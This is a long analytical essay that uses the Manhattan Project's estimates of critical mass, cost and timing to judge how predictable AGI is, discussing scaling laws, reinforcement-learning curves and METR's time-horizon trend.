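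There is no agreed way to measure that output. Counting papers would be easy, but AI can help scientists write more papers without making more discoveries. Scientists outside the mission also use AI, so if productivity rose, Genesis might not be the cause. Groves, by contrast, could measure how much uranium-235 his plants delivered.

The mission also has many aims. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) groups them under energy, scientific discovery and national security, and the projects range from fusion power to childhood cancer. MeriTalk reports that Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to name a single achievement that would define success. The mission would continue if either the fusion or the cancer research failed, and a breakthrough in fusion would still leave the cancer research to complete.

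Genesis may still be a good programme. Trump's order compared it with the wartime project only in urgency and ambition, and a range of projects may suit science better than a single large one. But Genesis does not aim to build AGI, so even if it had a very successful decade, we would learn little about how long a crash programme to build AGI would take.

Some parts of the mission have clearer endpoints. In September 2026 the Energy Department launched a competition to speed up work on the first fault-tolerant quantum computer, which would keep errors low enough to run long calculations. Physicists could disagree about the exact standard, but they could test a machine against it.

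### Narrower milestones

The lack of a finish line is a serious problem for someone who predicts the year of AGI without defining it, but much less so for someone who predicts a specific achievement. Even the spread of electricity had checkable milestones, such as the year it reached half of American homes.

Martin and Halina set narrow AI aside, although they accept that it usually has a clear test, such as beating the best human at a task. But a well-defined goal can also be very large. Automating a particular research job, as OpenAI plans to do in stages, would matter far more than building a chess program, and it could have a finish line if someone defined in advance what counts as success.

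Those terms would have to cover the tasks, the tools, the amount of human help, the success rate and who judges the results. For example, a system might have to complete 80% of a set of week-long research tasks without help. Outside researchers would choose the tasks and mark the work. People might disagree about the 80% figure, but they would know when a system had reached it.

Leaving out one of these terms can make a forecast impossible to settle. Suppose that in the spring of 2026 two people had bet on whether any model would score 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. Astra easily passed that mark with the Provider Adapter but fell more than 30 points short with the standard harness. Unless they had specified a harness, both could reasonably have claimed to have won.

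A clear test can also miss what the forecaster cares about. Trinity was unusual because the device that exploded was essentially the same design as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki less than four weeks later. A model that masters unfamiliar games has not shown that it can run a laboratory. Testing a model on a research job is more informative because the tasks are close to the work the forecaster wants to know about.

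Even the Manhattan Project had a finish line only as an effort to build a weapon, and Martin and Halina point out that it was a straightforward success only by that measure. The Franck Report, written by a group of physicists in Chicago in 1945, warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, but it did not change the decision. Someone in 1942 could have predicted when the United States would have a working bomb and checked the answer three years later, but no single event would have settled a prediction about when governments would bring nuclear weapons under control.

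## How well the bomb's size, cost and date were foreseen

Several groups tried to predict how much uranium a bomb would need, what it would cost and when it would be ready. If the bomb was a known-scope project, their estimates should have been roughly right from the beginning, or at least by the time Groves took charge in September 1942.

### Two unknown quantities

Ord explains that the cost of a uranium bomb depended on the amount of uranium-235 it needed multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. Both were very uncertain in 1939, and errors in them multiply, so a planner whose estimates were both ten times too low would expect a bomb to cost a hundredth of its true price.

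Planners could also work out the time needed "by simple division" of the critical mass by the rate of separation, according to sanxiyn, a commenter replying to van Merwijk (2022) on *Manhattan project for aligned AI*. Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium-235 a day. It could supply a 600-gram bomb in less than a day and the 51 kg in the Hiroshima bomb in under two months, but a 40-tonne bomb would take about 110 years. Physicists calculated critical masses at both ends of this range within a year of each other.

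The division leaves out the time needed to build the plant. By the end of the war the Americans were making enough uranium for a bomb about every two months, but only after roughly two years of building and repairing the plants. Sanxiyn, who cites no sources, also says that electromagnetic separation basically worked as designed. Lenfle reports that every separation method was behind schedule in early 1944, which suggests that separation was harder than Sanxiyn implies.

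### The critical mass

In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimated critical mass of 44 tons (about 40 tonnes), or 13 tons with a reflector, a surrounding layer that bounces escaping neutrons back. Ord treats these as figures for uranium-235, but *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) says Perrin's calculation was for uranium in general. It also says that Frisch asked Peierls early in 1940 what would happen if they considered only the lighter isotope, uranium-235. Perrin's figures were therefore probably not for the bomb's material, and it would be unfair to say he was wrong about that material by a factor of a thousand.

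Frisch and Peierls needed uranium-235's fission cross-section, the effective target size a nucleus presents to a neutron. A neutron travels an average distance of 1/(Nσ) before causing a fission, where N is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section. In their memorandum, reprinted in Ptak (2008), they assumed a cross-section of 10 barns (10⁻²³ square centimetres), which gave a distance of 2.6 cm. They put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size would weigh about 600 grams.

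*Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the correct critical mass as 46 kg. The true cross-section is about 1.2 barns, and Frisch and Peierls used a value eight times too large. Because the mass of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, this mistake alone would have made their answer nearly 600 times too small. It was only 77 times too small because other assumptions partly offset the mistake. For example, they used too low a density for the metal and ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei and stay inside the metal for longer.

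An American measurement published in 1939 implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, suspected that this was too low and started a programme of measurements at Liverpool. By 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee had estimated the critical mass at 9 to 43 kg.

In November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a bare sphere would have a critical mass of 27 kg if the cross-section was 3 barns and 720 kg if it was 0.5 barns. A good reflector would reduce either mass by a factor of about eight, so the academy gave an overall range of 2 to 100 kg for a bomb. Although this range was wide, the academy thought 27 kg was the more likely bare mass, and that is within a factor of two of the true value.

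In 1943, physicists at Los Alamos put the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 60 kg. They were partly lucky, because they overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits and underestimated how many neutrons it releases, and the two errors roughly cancelled. In 1942, Oppenheimer had estimated the fission cross-section, which measures how readily the uranium splits, as 2 barns, give or take 0.5, but the true value lay outside that range. Mark Chadwick describes how the estimated critical masses swung widely as the laboratory measured these quantities better, and how the scientists' mood swung with them.

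When the laboratory opened in April 1943, the physicist Robert Serber told new staff that the critical masses were "still quite uncertain", as *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) recounts, and that finding them would eventually require tests with real material. The larger uranium spheres for such tests reached the experimenters only in April 1945, so the laboratory had to do most of its design work before anyone could check the critical masses directly.

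### The estimates and what happened

The MAUD Committee (1941) made the first detailed prediction of the whole project. The table compares its figures with earlier and later ones. For money and material, the last column shows how many times larger the outcome was than the estimate. For dates, it compares the actual wait with the predicted one.

| Date | Who made it | Quantity | Estimate | Outcome | Ratio |
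|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | Critical mass of uranium | 44 tons | 46 kg of uranium-235 | Not comparable |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Critical mass of uranium-235 | 0.6 kg | 46 kg | 77 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Uranium-235 in a bomb | 11 kg | 51 kg | 4.5 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Explosive effect, in TNT | 1,800 tons | About 13,000 tons | 7 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Separation plant | $20 million | At least $870 million | 44 |
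| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, according to Ord | Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | $97 million | 70 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Wait for the first bomb's material | 2.5 years | About 4 years | 1.6 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Uranium-235 in a bomb | 2 to 100 kg | 51 kg | Within range |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Separation plant | $50 to $100 million | At least $870 million | 9 to 17 |
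| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Wait for bombs | 3 to 4 years | 3.75 years | Within range |
| Mid-1942 | American planners | Wait for the first bombs | About 2 years | About 3 years | 1.5 |
| December 1944 | Groves | Wait for the uranium bomb | 7 months | 7 months | 1 |

The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, about 80% of which was uranium-235. Its designers used more than twice the critical mass for that design, so MAUD's estimate of the minimum needed was closer than the table suggests. MAUD also predicted the yield per kilogram of uranium-235 well, expecting about 160 tons of TNT where the bomb delivered about 255. The MAUD report's total of 1,800 tons describes the damage. Ord gives the total as 3,600 tons, perhaps because he counts all the energy released.

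The American academy's estimate of the damage was less accurate. It expected a kilogram of uranium to release as much energy as 300 tons of TNT, but to cause only as much destruction as 30 tons, because it thought so sudden an explosion would waste most of the energy. A calculation added to an appendix gave an even lower figure, with 20 kg of uranium equivalent to only 30 tons of TNT. That would have made the bomb hardly worth building, but the academy considered it much less likely than its main estimate.

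### Checking the costs

Ord's figure for the cost of MAUD's plant correctly converts the report's £5 million at four dollars to the pound. Ptak's copy of the report says £95 million, probably because the pound sign was misread as a nine. Using that figure would change the verdict on MAUD's foresight, because the estimate would then have been wrong by a factor of only about two.

Ord's figure for the plant's output is a larger problem. Ord writes that the $20 million would buy a plant capable of ten bombs a year, but the first part of the MAUD report puts the output at a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month. The American plants were making roughly 0.8 kg a day when the war ended, so the same output cost about 50 times what MAUD expected. If MAUD's plant had been capable of only ten bombs a year, as Ord writes, the same output would have cost only about 14 times what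 MAUD expected.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on the gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants at about $990 million by the end of 1945, which supports Ord's claim that the plants cost more than 40 times the estimate. MAUD had planned to use only gaseous diffusion. The gaseous diffusion plant alone cost $512 million, 26 times MAUD's figure, and still depended on the other plants.

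The running cost is harder to check. MAUD's general statement gives no cost per bomb, and the detailed cost estimates are in the technical second part, according to AIP's catalogue entry, *Report by MAUD Committee on the use of uranium for a bomb*. Ord calculates the actual running cost per bomb by dividing $291 million of operating costs by the three bombs' worth of uranium that he thinks the plants could have made by the end of 1945. His calculation includes the early months, when the plants produced little, so MAUD's estimate probably looks somewhat worse than it would against a plant in steady operation.

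Ord's ratio of 70 is the product of two underestimates. A bomb used about five times as much uranium-235 as the 10 kg he attributes to MAUD, and the larger error was in the cost of separating each kilogram, which was about 14 times the estimate.

Physicists could reduce their uncertainty about the critical mass by measuring tiny samples and improving their calculations, but they had no comparable way to learn what a huge factory would cost. MAUD's members thought they had gone nearly as far as they could in the laboratory, and that separation was not "unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering". They had based their estimate on existing types of gauze, whereas the Americans later struggled for years to make a suitable barrier. The academy was more cautious and called its cost figures "only the roughest estimates", but it too expected a plant to cost about a tenth as much as the real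 ones did.

Some of the extra spending was meant to save time. *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*, a chapter of the American government's official report, explains that the project paid more for several plants than it would have if it could have waited months or years. The cost ratios therefore reflect the Americans' hurry as well as their ignorance. But MAUD had also wanted the bomb as soon as possible, so hurry can explain only part of the difference.

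The decision to build the bomb could stand despite such large errors because a bomb was so valuable to a country at war. In an appendix to the academy's report, Kistiakowsky estimated that dropping 4,000 tons of ordinary explosives would take 1,000 bomber flights and cost $50 million, mostly in aircraft and crews. At that rate, matching the Hiroshima bomb would have cost about $160 million. That is more than Ord's figure of $97 million for running the separation plants, but his figure excludes the cost of building them.

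### The dates

Forecasts of the date were much more accurate than forecasts of the cost. MAUD expected material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 if no major difficulty "of an entirely unforeseen character" arose. It also warned that any delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount. Groves took charge fourteen months after the report. Adding those months to MAUD's date gives early 1945, about half a year before Hiroshima.

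The academy's estimate of three or four years from November 1941 was correct. This was an impressive forecast, but it depended on the country spending "all possible effort" on the work. The academy also got the date right while expecting to rely on gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, and the project soon gave up on the centrifuge.

American planners became too optimistic in mid-1942, when they hoped to have a few bombs by July 1944. By that December, the committee overseeing the project mainly hoped for bombs in the first half of 1945 instead. At the end of 1944, Groves told General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that the uranium bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945, which was almost exactly right. By then the gun design was nearly finished and the plants were either running or about to start, so he was mostly estimating how fast the plants could produce uranium.

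As of late 1941, the bomb looks a lot like a project of known scope to someone forecasting only its date, but much less like one to someone forecasting its cost. The Americans could be wrong about the cost by a factor of ten or more and still finish on time, which a private company or a smaller country could not have done.

### Two bombs in three days

Ord also sees the three days between the two bombs as evidence of good prediction, since the gap was less than 1% of the three years of work. He thinks this was partly coincidence and partly the result of accurate timetabling, helped by a budget that let the project put more resources into whichever bomb was falling behind.

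The three days between the Hiroshima and Nagasaki raids are weak evidence of when each bomb was ready. A plutonium device had exploded at Trinity on 16 July, 21 days before Hiroshima. The army had also planned the second raid for 11 August and brought it forward because of the weather. If two finishing dates each vary independently with a standard deviation of three months, they will fall within three days of each other about 2% of the time and within 21 days about 13% of the time, so a 21-day gap is much less surprising.

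Moving resources to the slower bomb would also bring the finishing dates together, even if the original schedule had been poor. This happened in 1944, when Oppenheimer switched to implosion and Groves added the thermal diffusion plant. Both men were responding to problems they had not put in the schedule. They needed good short-term estimates to know where help was most useful, so Ord is right to give them some credit. But the close finish is better evidence that they could correct the plan than that they could predict three years ahead.

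### How far away experts thought the bomb was

Before 1940, most of the leading experts who gave an opinion were sceptical. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the experiments he had in mind, which fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they released. Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction, which would avoid this problem.

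Early in 1939, just after the news of fission, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", according to Szilard. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Bohr objected that year that making a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory. When he later saw the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right, but Ord points out that at its peak the project used only about 0.4% of the country's GDP and 0.2% of its workers.

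British scientists were no more hopeful. Henry Tizard, who advised the government on air defence, put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to one. George Thomson, who led some of the first British experiments, had decided by February 1940 that a chain reaction in natural uranium was not worth pursuing. Seventeen months later, the MAUD Committee, which Thomson chaired, reported that a bomb was practicable. Its members wrote that they had started "with more skepticism than belief".

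American physicists took longer to decide. By the summer of 1940 they could state the problem fairly clearly but did not yet know whether they would ever get a chain reaction, according to *Statement Of The Problem*. Experiments that spring had left the chain reaction unproven but "still further from being definitely disproven", according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

In 1942 Germany decided not to pursue a bomb. An anonymous report to the army that spring put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kg, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). This was about as good as the American academy's range, so the official reason for holding back cannot have been a belief that the critical mass was impossibly large. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that physicists told him in the autumn of 1942 not to count on a bomb for three or four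 years. He dropped the effort because he did not expect a bomb to matter in the war.

The American academy had given the same estimate of three or four years as a reason to start. German and American leaders disagreed less about how long a bomb would take than about whether they had the resources to build one. Speer's memory may be unreliable or self-serving, but the estimate he reported was reasonable. The Americans, with far greater resources than Germany had, finished just under three years after that autumn.

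Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, was much further from the truth. When he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, he did not believe it was a nuclear bomb, because he could not imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that his earlier figure had been 50 kg. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that the physicist Hans Bethe concluded Heisenberg had never worked out the critical mass during the war, and noted that he calculated it correctly soon afterwards. Heisenberg apparently doubted the bomb because he had not yet done that calculation.

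### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used some of this history in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone in a building knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. He argued that there will be no comparable signal for AGI, because a major technology can seem decades away to experts, and even to the people about to build it, until shortly before it arrives. If so, experts' feeling that AGI is remote is weak evidence that it is.

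Yudkowsky's two main examples are Wilbur Wright and Fermi. Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi gave a chain reaction only a 10% chance, and in December 1942 he started the first reactor. Yudkowsky also recalled that Fermi later said power from fission was fifty years away, but admitted that he had not kept the source.

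Fermi's 10% is weaker evidence than it appears. He was estimating the chance that a chain reaction was possible at all, not how long it would take to build one. He also spoke before anyone had measured how many neutrons fission releases. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement showing enough for a chain reaction, and by July Fermi was working out how to arrange the uranium in a reactor. His strong doubts lasted a few months and ended well before he succeeded.

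Thomson's change of mind is a better example for Yudkowsky, since Thomson went from giving up on natural uranium to recommending a bomb in less than a year and a half. In August 1940, five years before Hiroshima, most informed Americans would have said that nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. But by November 1941, nearly four years before Hiroshima, an official committee had predicted the date correctly. From then on, the people building the bomb did not think it was remote, and those who were wrong about the date usually expected it too soon.

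Famous mistakes also give a biased picture, because few people quote the experts who correctly said a technology was far away. Yudkowsky accepts that a technology doesn't usually arrive two years after someone says it will take fifty. His argument relies only on the weaker claim that experts say much the same thing whether the technology is near or far.

How much an expert's scepticism should change a forecast depends on how often experts are sceptical when a technology is near and how often when it is remote. Suppose they call a technology remote 90% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it is about to arrive. Someone who started with a 10% chance that it was near should lower that to about 7% after hearing a sceptic. If experts were sceptical only 10% of the time when it was near, the chance should fall to about 1%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones cannot be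 estimated from the history of one bomb.

The history suggests asking what a sceptic's doubt depends on. Fermi's doubt depended on the number of neutrons, which experimenters could measure within weeks, while Bohr's depended on the difficulty of separating isotopes, which remained uncertain until the factories were running. A forecaster in early 1939 should have expected to learn whether Fermi was right much sooner than whether Bohr was.

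The public had almost no warning, mainly because the British and American governments kept their reports secret. Anyone who read the academy's report in November 1941 and believed the country would make the effort it called for would have expected a bomb by the end of 1945.

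## Whether scaling laws do for AI what nuclear physics did for the bomb

In November 1941, the National Academy of Sciences could predict when the bomb would be ready partly because physicists could explain why it should work. They understood the mechanism, a chain reaction, and could estimate the threshold, the critical mass, before anyone had built a device that reached it. AI developers who say their progress is predictable usually point to scaling laws. These laws predict a model's error, sometimes very accurately, but nobody knows what level of error would amount to AGI.

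### A curve with no marked point

A scaling law often takes this form:

L = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

L is the model's error, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. C is the computing power used to train it. L₀ is the error that would remain however much computing power developers used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible error, where a sets its size and b sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows. Researchers find all three constants by training small models and fitting a curve to the results. Theorists have suggested why the curve might have this shape, but nobody can calculate the constants for a new kind of model without first training some.

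Suppose the exponent b is 0.05, about the value Kaplan and colleagues reported for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Ten times as much computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times as much computing power cuts the error by about 29%. Halving the error would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much computing power.

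It is hard to tell what such a change means for a user. Suppose a model has a total error of 2.0, of which 0.3 is reducible. On the usual scale, it gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 13.5%. A thousand times more computing power would lower the error to 1.91 and raise that probability to about 14.8%. Nobody could tell from the equation whether the better model could run a research project that the worse one could not.

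Human performance does not offer a natural threshold, because language models passed human level on the quantity that scaling laws describe while they were still far from doing most human work. When Shlegeris and colleagues tested people at predicting the next token in 2022, the people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3.

Fermi's team and AI developers both made predictions by extending a line through measurements, but only Fermi's team had a theory that told them which value to look for. As they added layers to their reactor in late 1942, they measured the neutrons inside it to predict when it would reach the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Below that threshold, a reactor multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The multiplication is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99,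 and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. The team could therefore plot a quantity that would fall to zero at the threshold, and extend the line to find the layer at which it would get there.

Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Levin and Maas considered in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) whether scaling alone could produce AGI. If it could, they wrote, developers would reach AGI by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), "whether this would come at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". They thought it more likely that AGI, which they called "relatively poorly theorized", still needed basic research. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but whether scaling is enough remains unsettled.

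The constants in scaling laws are also less stable than those in physics. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally. They supported this by training Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but outperformed it with about the same computing power. They estimated L₀ at 1.69, but in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the DeepMind data from a graph, refitted the curve and got about 1.82.

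Physicists also revised their nuclear constants, but they were measuring fixed properties of uranium-235, so better measurements brought them closer to the true values. The constants in a scaling law depend on the training data, model design and training method. Developers change all of these, often to try to improve the curve.

### From error to performance

Most people who forecast AI want to know what a model will be able to do, so they have to predict its performance on tasks from its error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes attempts to predict both. The company fitted a curve of the form above to small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final error on company code kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very close.

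The GPT-4 Technical Report describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Predictions like these help a company decide whether an expensive training run will pay off, but they are less useful to someone forecasting AGI, who cares most about tasks that today's models cannot do. If small models never solve a problem, their scores provide almost nothing to extrapolate from.

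The same report gives an example of a trend that reversed. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The correct answer depends on the odds at the time, but the question also reveals whether the person won. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it answered nearly every question correctly.

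*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on tasks followed a predictable curve only 39% of the time. On other tasks, performance got worse with scale, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the shape of the curve completely.

Krajewski and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in December 2025. Earlier researchers had usually predicted a model's error and then converted it into a test score, so mistakes in the two steps could compound. Krajewski's team fitted a curve relating test scores directly to computing power. When they kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed, a simple power law described scores on several popular tests well, for models with up to 17 billion parameters.

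The two findings are compatible. A company that trains a series of models by one consistent method has a good chance of predicting how well the next will do on a familiar test. An outsider comparing models that different companies trained in different ways is much less likely to predict this correctly. Neither can use a scaling curve to predict performance on a job that nobody has a test for.

Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Khatri and colleagues studied how this scales in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

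R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves after training with computing power C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the computing power at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It scores 40% when C equals M, about 56% with ten times as much computing power and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. Beyond that, more computing power adds almost nothing to the score unless the developers change the method.

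In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run and correctly predicted how the run would continue up to 100,000. This is useful evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but they extrapolated by a factor of only two, while OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's error by a factor of 10,000.

The ceiling is the closest thing to a marked point on any of these curves, but it shows only where one method stops improving on one kind of problem. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods had higher ceilings than others. A forecaster can't tell from the ceiling of today's method whether somebody will find a better method next year, so the ceiling doesn't resolve the disagreement between people who think AI needs new principles and people who expect ordinary improvements to be enough.

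### METR's time horizon

METR, a research institute that tests AI models, measures progress in a way that is easier to relate to human work. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and test which ones each model can complete. They then fit a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) credits METR's work with helping to make discussion of when AI could automate AI research more empirical, after it had been "mostly handwaving".

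METR put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The rate of growth depends on the starting date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

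These differences become large over several doublings. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The table extrapolates each rate from 16 hours in that month to a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000.

| Period behind the estimate | Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
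|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, is probably too fast. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is less than a third of a doubling, so at the 89-day rate it would move a date in the table by only a few weeks. But because the correction lowers the horizons of recent models most, it also makes the recent rise less steep. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Britain's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, and Anthropic wrote in June that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months.

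Models are also becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures as not robust. Too few of its tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. The horizon is therefore a poor way to tell whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down since then.

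Even below 16 hours, a horizon does not directly measure how much of an employee's work a model can take over. Most employers would want a success rate well above 50%, and when METR introduced the measure in 2025, it found that the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model that can do a task that takes a newcomer a day may therefore save an experienced colleague only an hour or two.

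### What follows from a stable trend

No theory explains the exponential rise in the time horizon. Nobody has derived it from the way models learn or calculated where it should stop, so forecasters have to decide how much to trust the trend based only on its record so far.

In 1993 the physicist Richard Gott suggested a rough rule for cases like this. If someone observes a trend at no special moment, and it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it will last at least another t years is T/(T + t). METR's trend had lasted about seven years by 2026, so by this rule it had a 78% chance of continuing for two more. The faster rate since 2024 had lasted about two and a half years, so it had a 56% chance of continuing for two more.

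Gott's rule leaves out almost everything a forecaster might know about AI, so these estimates are starting points, not serious forecasts. They also slightly overstate the faster trend's chances of lasting, because people chose 2024 as its start after seeing the graph. But the rule does show why it is reasonable to rely on an unexplained trend for a year or two but not for twenty.

Computer processors show how a trend can hold for decades and then fail. Their clock speeds rose from less than a million cycles a second in 1971 to more than three billion by 2004, then almost stopped rising because faster chips became too hot. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Before 2004, someone with only the two graphs would have had no reason to trust one trend more than the other, but an engineer who understood heat had reason to doubt that clock speeds would keep rising. AI's trends similarly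 depend on growing supplies of chips, electricity, data and money, and someone who understands those supplies may see a slowdown coming before it appears on METR's graph.

A trend also predicts only what was measured. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, a forecaster can say roughly when models will complete month-long software tasks half the time. To put a date on AGI, the forecaster also has to decide which horizon would count as AGI, and could reasonably choose a month, a year or a whole career. Going from a working month to a working year takes about three and a half doublings, or 14 months at that rate, so the choice changes the date, but not by decades. The larger risk is that METR's tasks leave out something essential to AGI, in which case no horizon on those tasks would be long enough to count.

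### Igniting the atmosphere

A good theory can also show that something will not happen. In the summer of 1942, while Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley was studying bomb design, Edward Teller noticed that an explosion would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He worried that the heat might make nuclei in the air or sea fuse, and that the energy released would spread the reaction around the world. Ord recounts that Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

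The physicists could check this fear by calculation. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. Very hot air also loses energy, mainly because its electrons radiate it away. The reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy faster than radiation removed it, so the ratio of the two rates had a threshold of 1, like k in a chain reaction. Teller and the others soon agreed that the reaction could not sustain itself, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller had begun with very pessimistic assumptions.

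Three of the project's scientists wrote up a version of the argument in 1946. Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every direct collision caused a reaction, which greatly exaggerated the danger. They still found, in a summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains". The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature.

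The scientists ended their report by calling more work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report dates from August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, although Häggström presents this doubt as one that remained when the project went ahead with the test. The scientists' earlier calculations were probably similar, but Teller admitted to Fermi in October 1945 that their conclusions before the first test had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

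In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take to set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the oceans. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and someone would have to explode a 20-million-megaton bomb. Physicists could therefore say that the Earth was safe, and also how different it would have to be to be in danger.

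The German programme does not seem to have got as far as the American one. Speer wrote that Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction, once started, could be kept under control "with absolute certainty". Ord notes that the Germans feared runaway fission, while Teller feared fusion. Without a calculation like the American one, Speer did not know whether a chain reaction could destroy the world, and Hitler joked about the possibility.

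People often attach a probability to the American calculation. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss and gives no probability. Kent still infers that Compton probably did cite the figure, because he never corrected the interview.

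### Castle Bravo

A later bomb test is a good reason to be careful about such calculations. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Ord, scientists at Los Alamos expected it to release as much energy as five million tons of TNT. It released three times that much, more than a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and spread fallout over a far larger area than the scientists had planned for.

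The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, so they removed much of the lithium-7 and ignored the rest. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced more fuel for fusion, and lithium-7 ended up contributing more energy than lithium-6.

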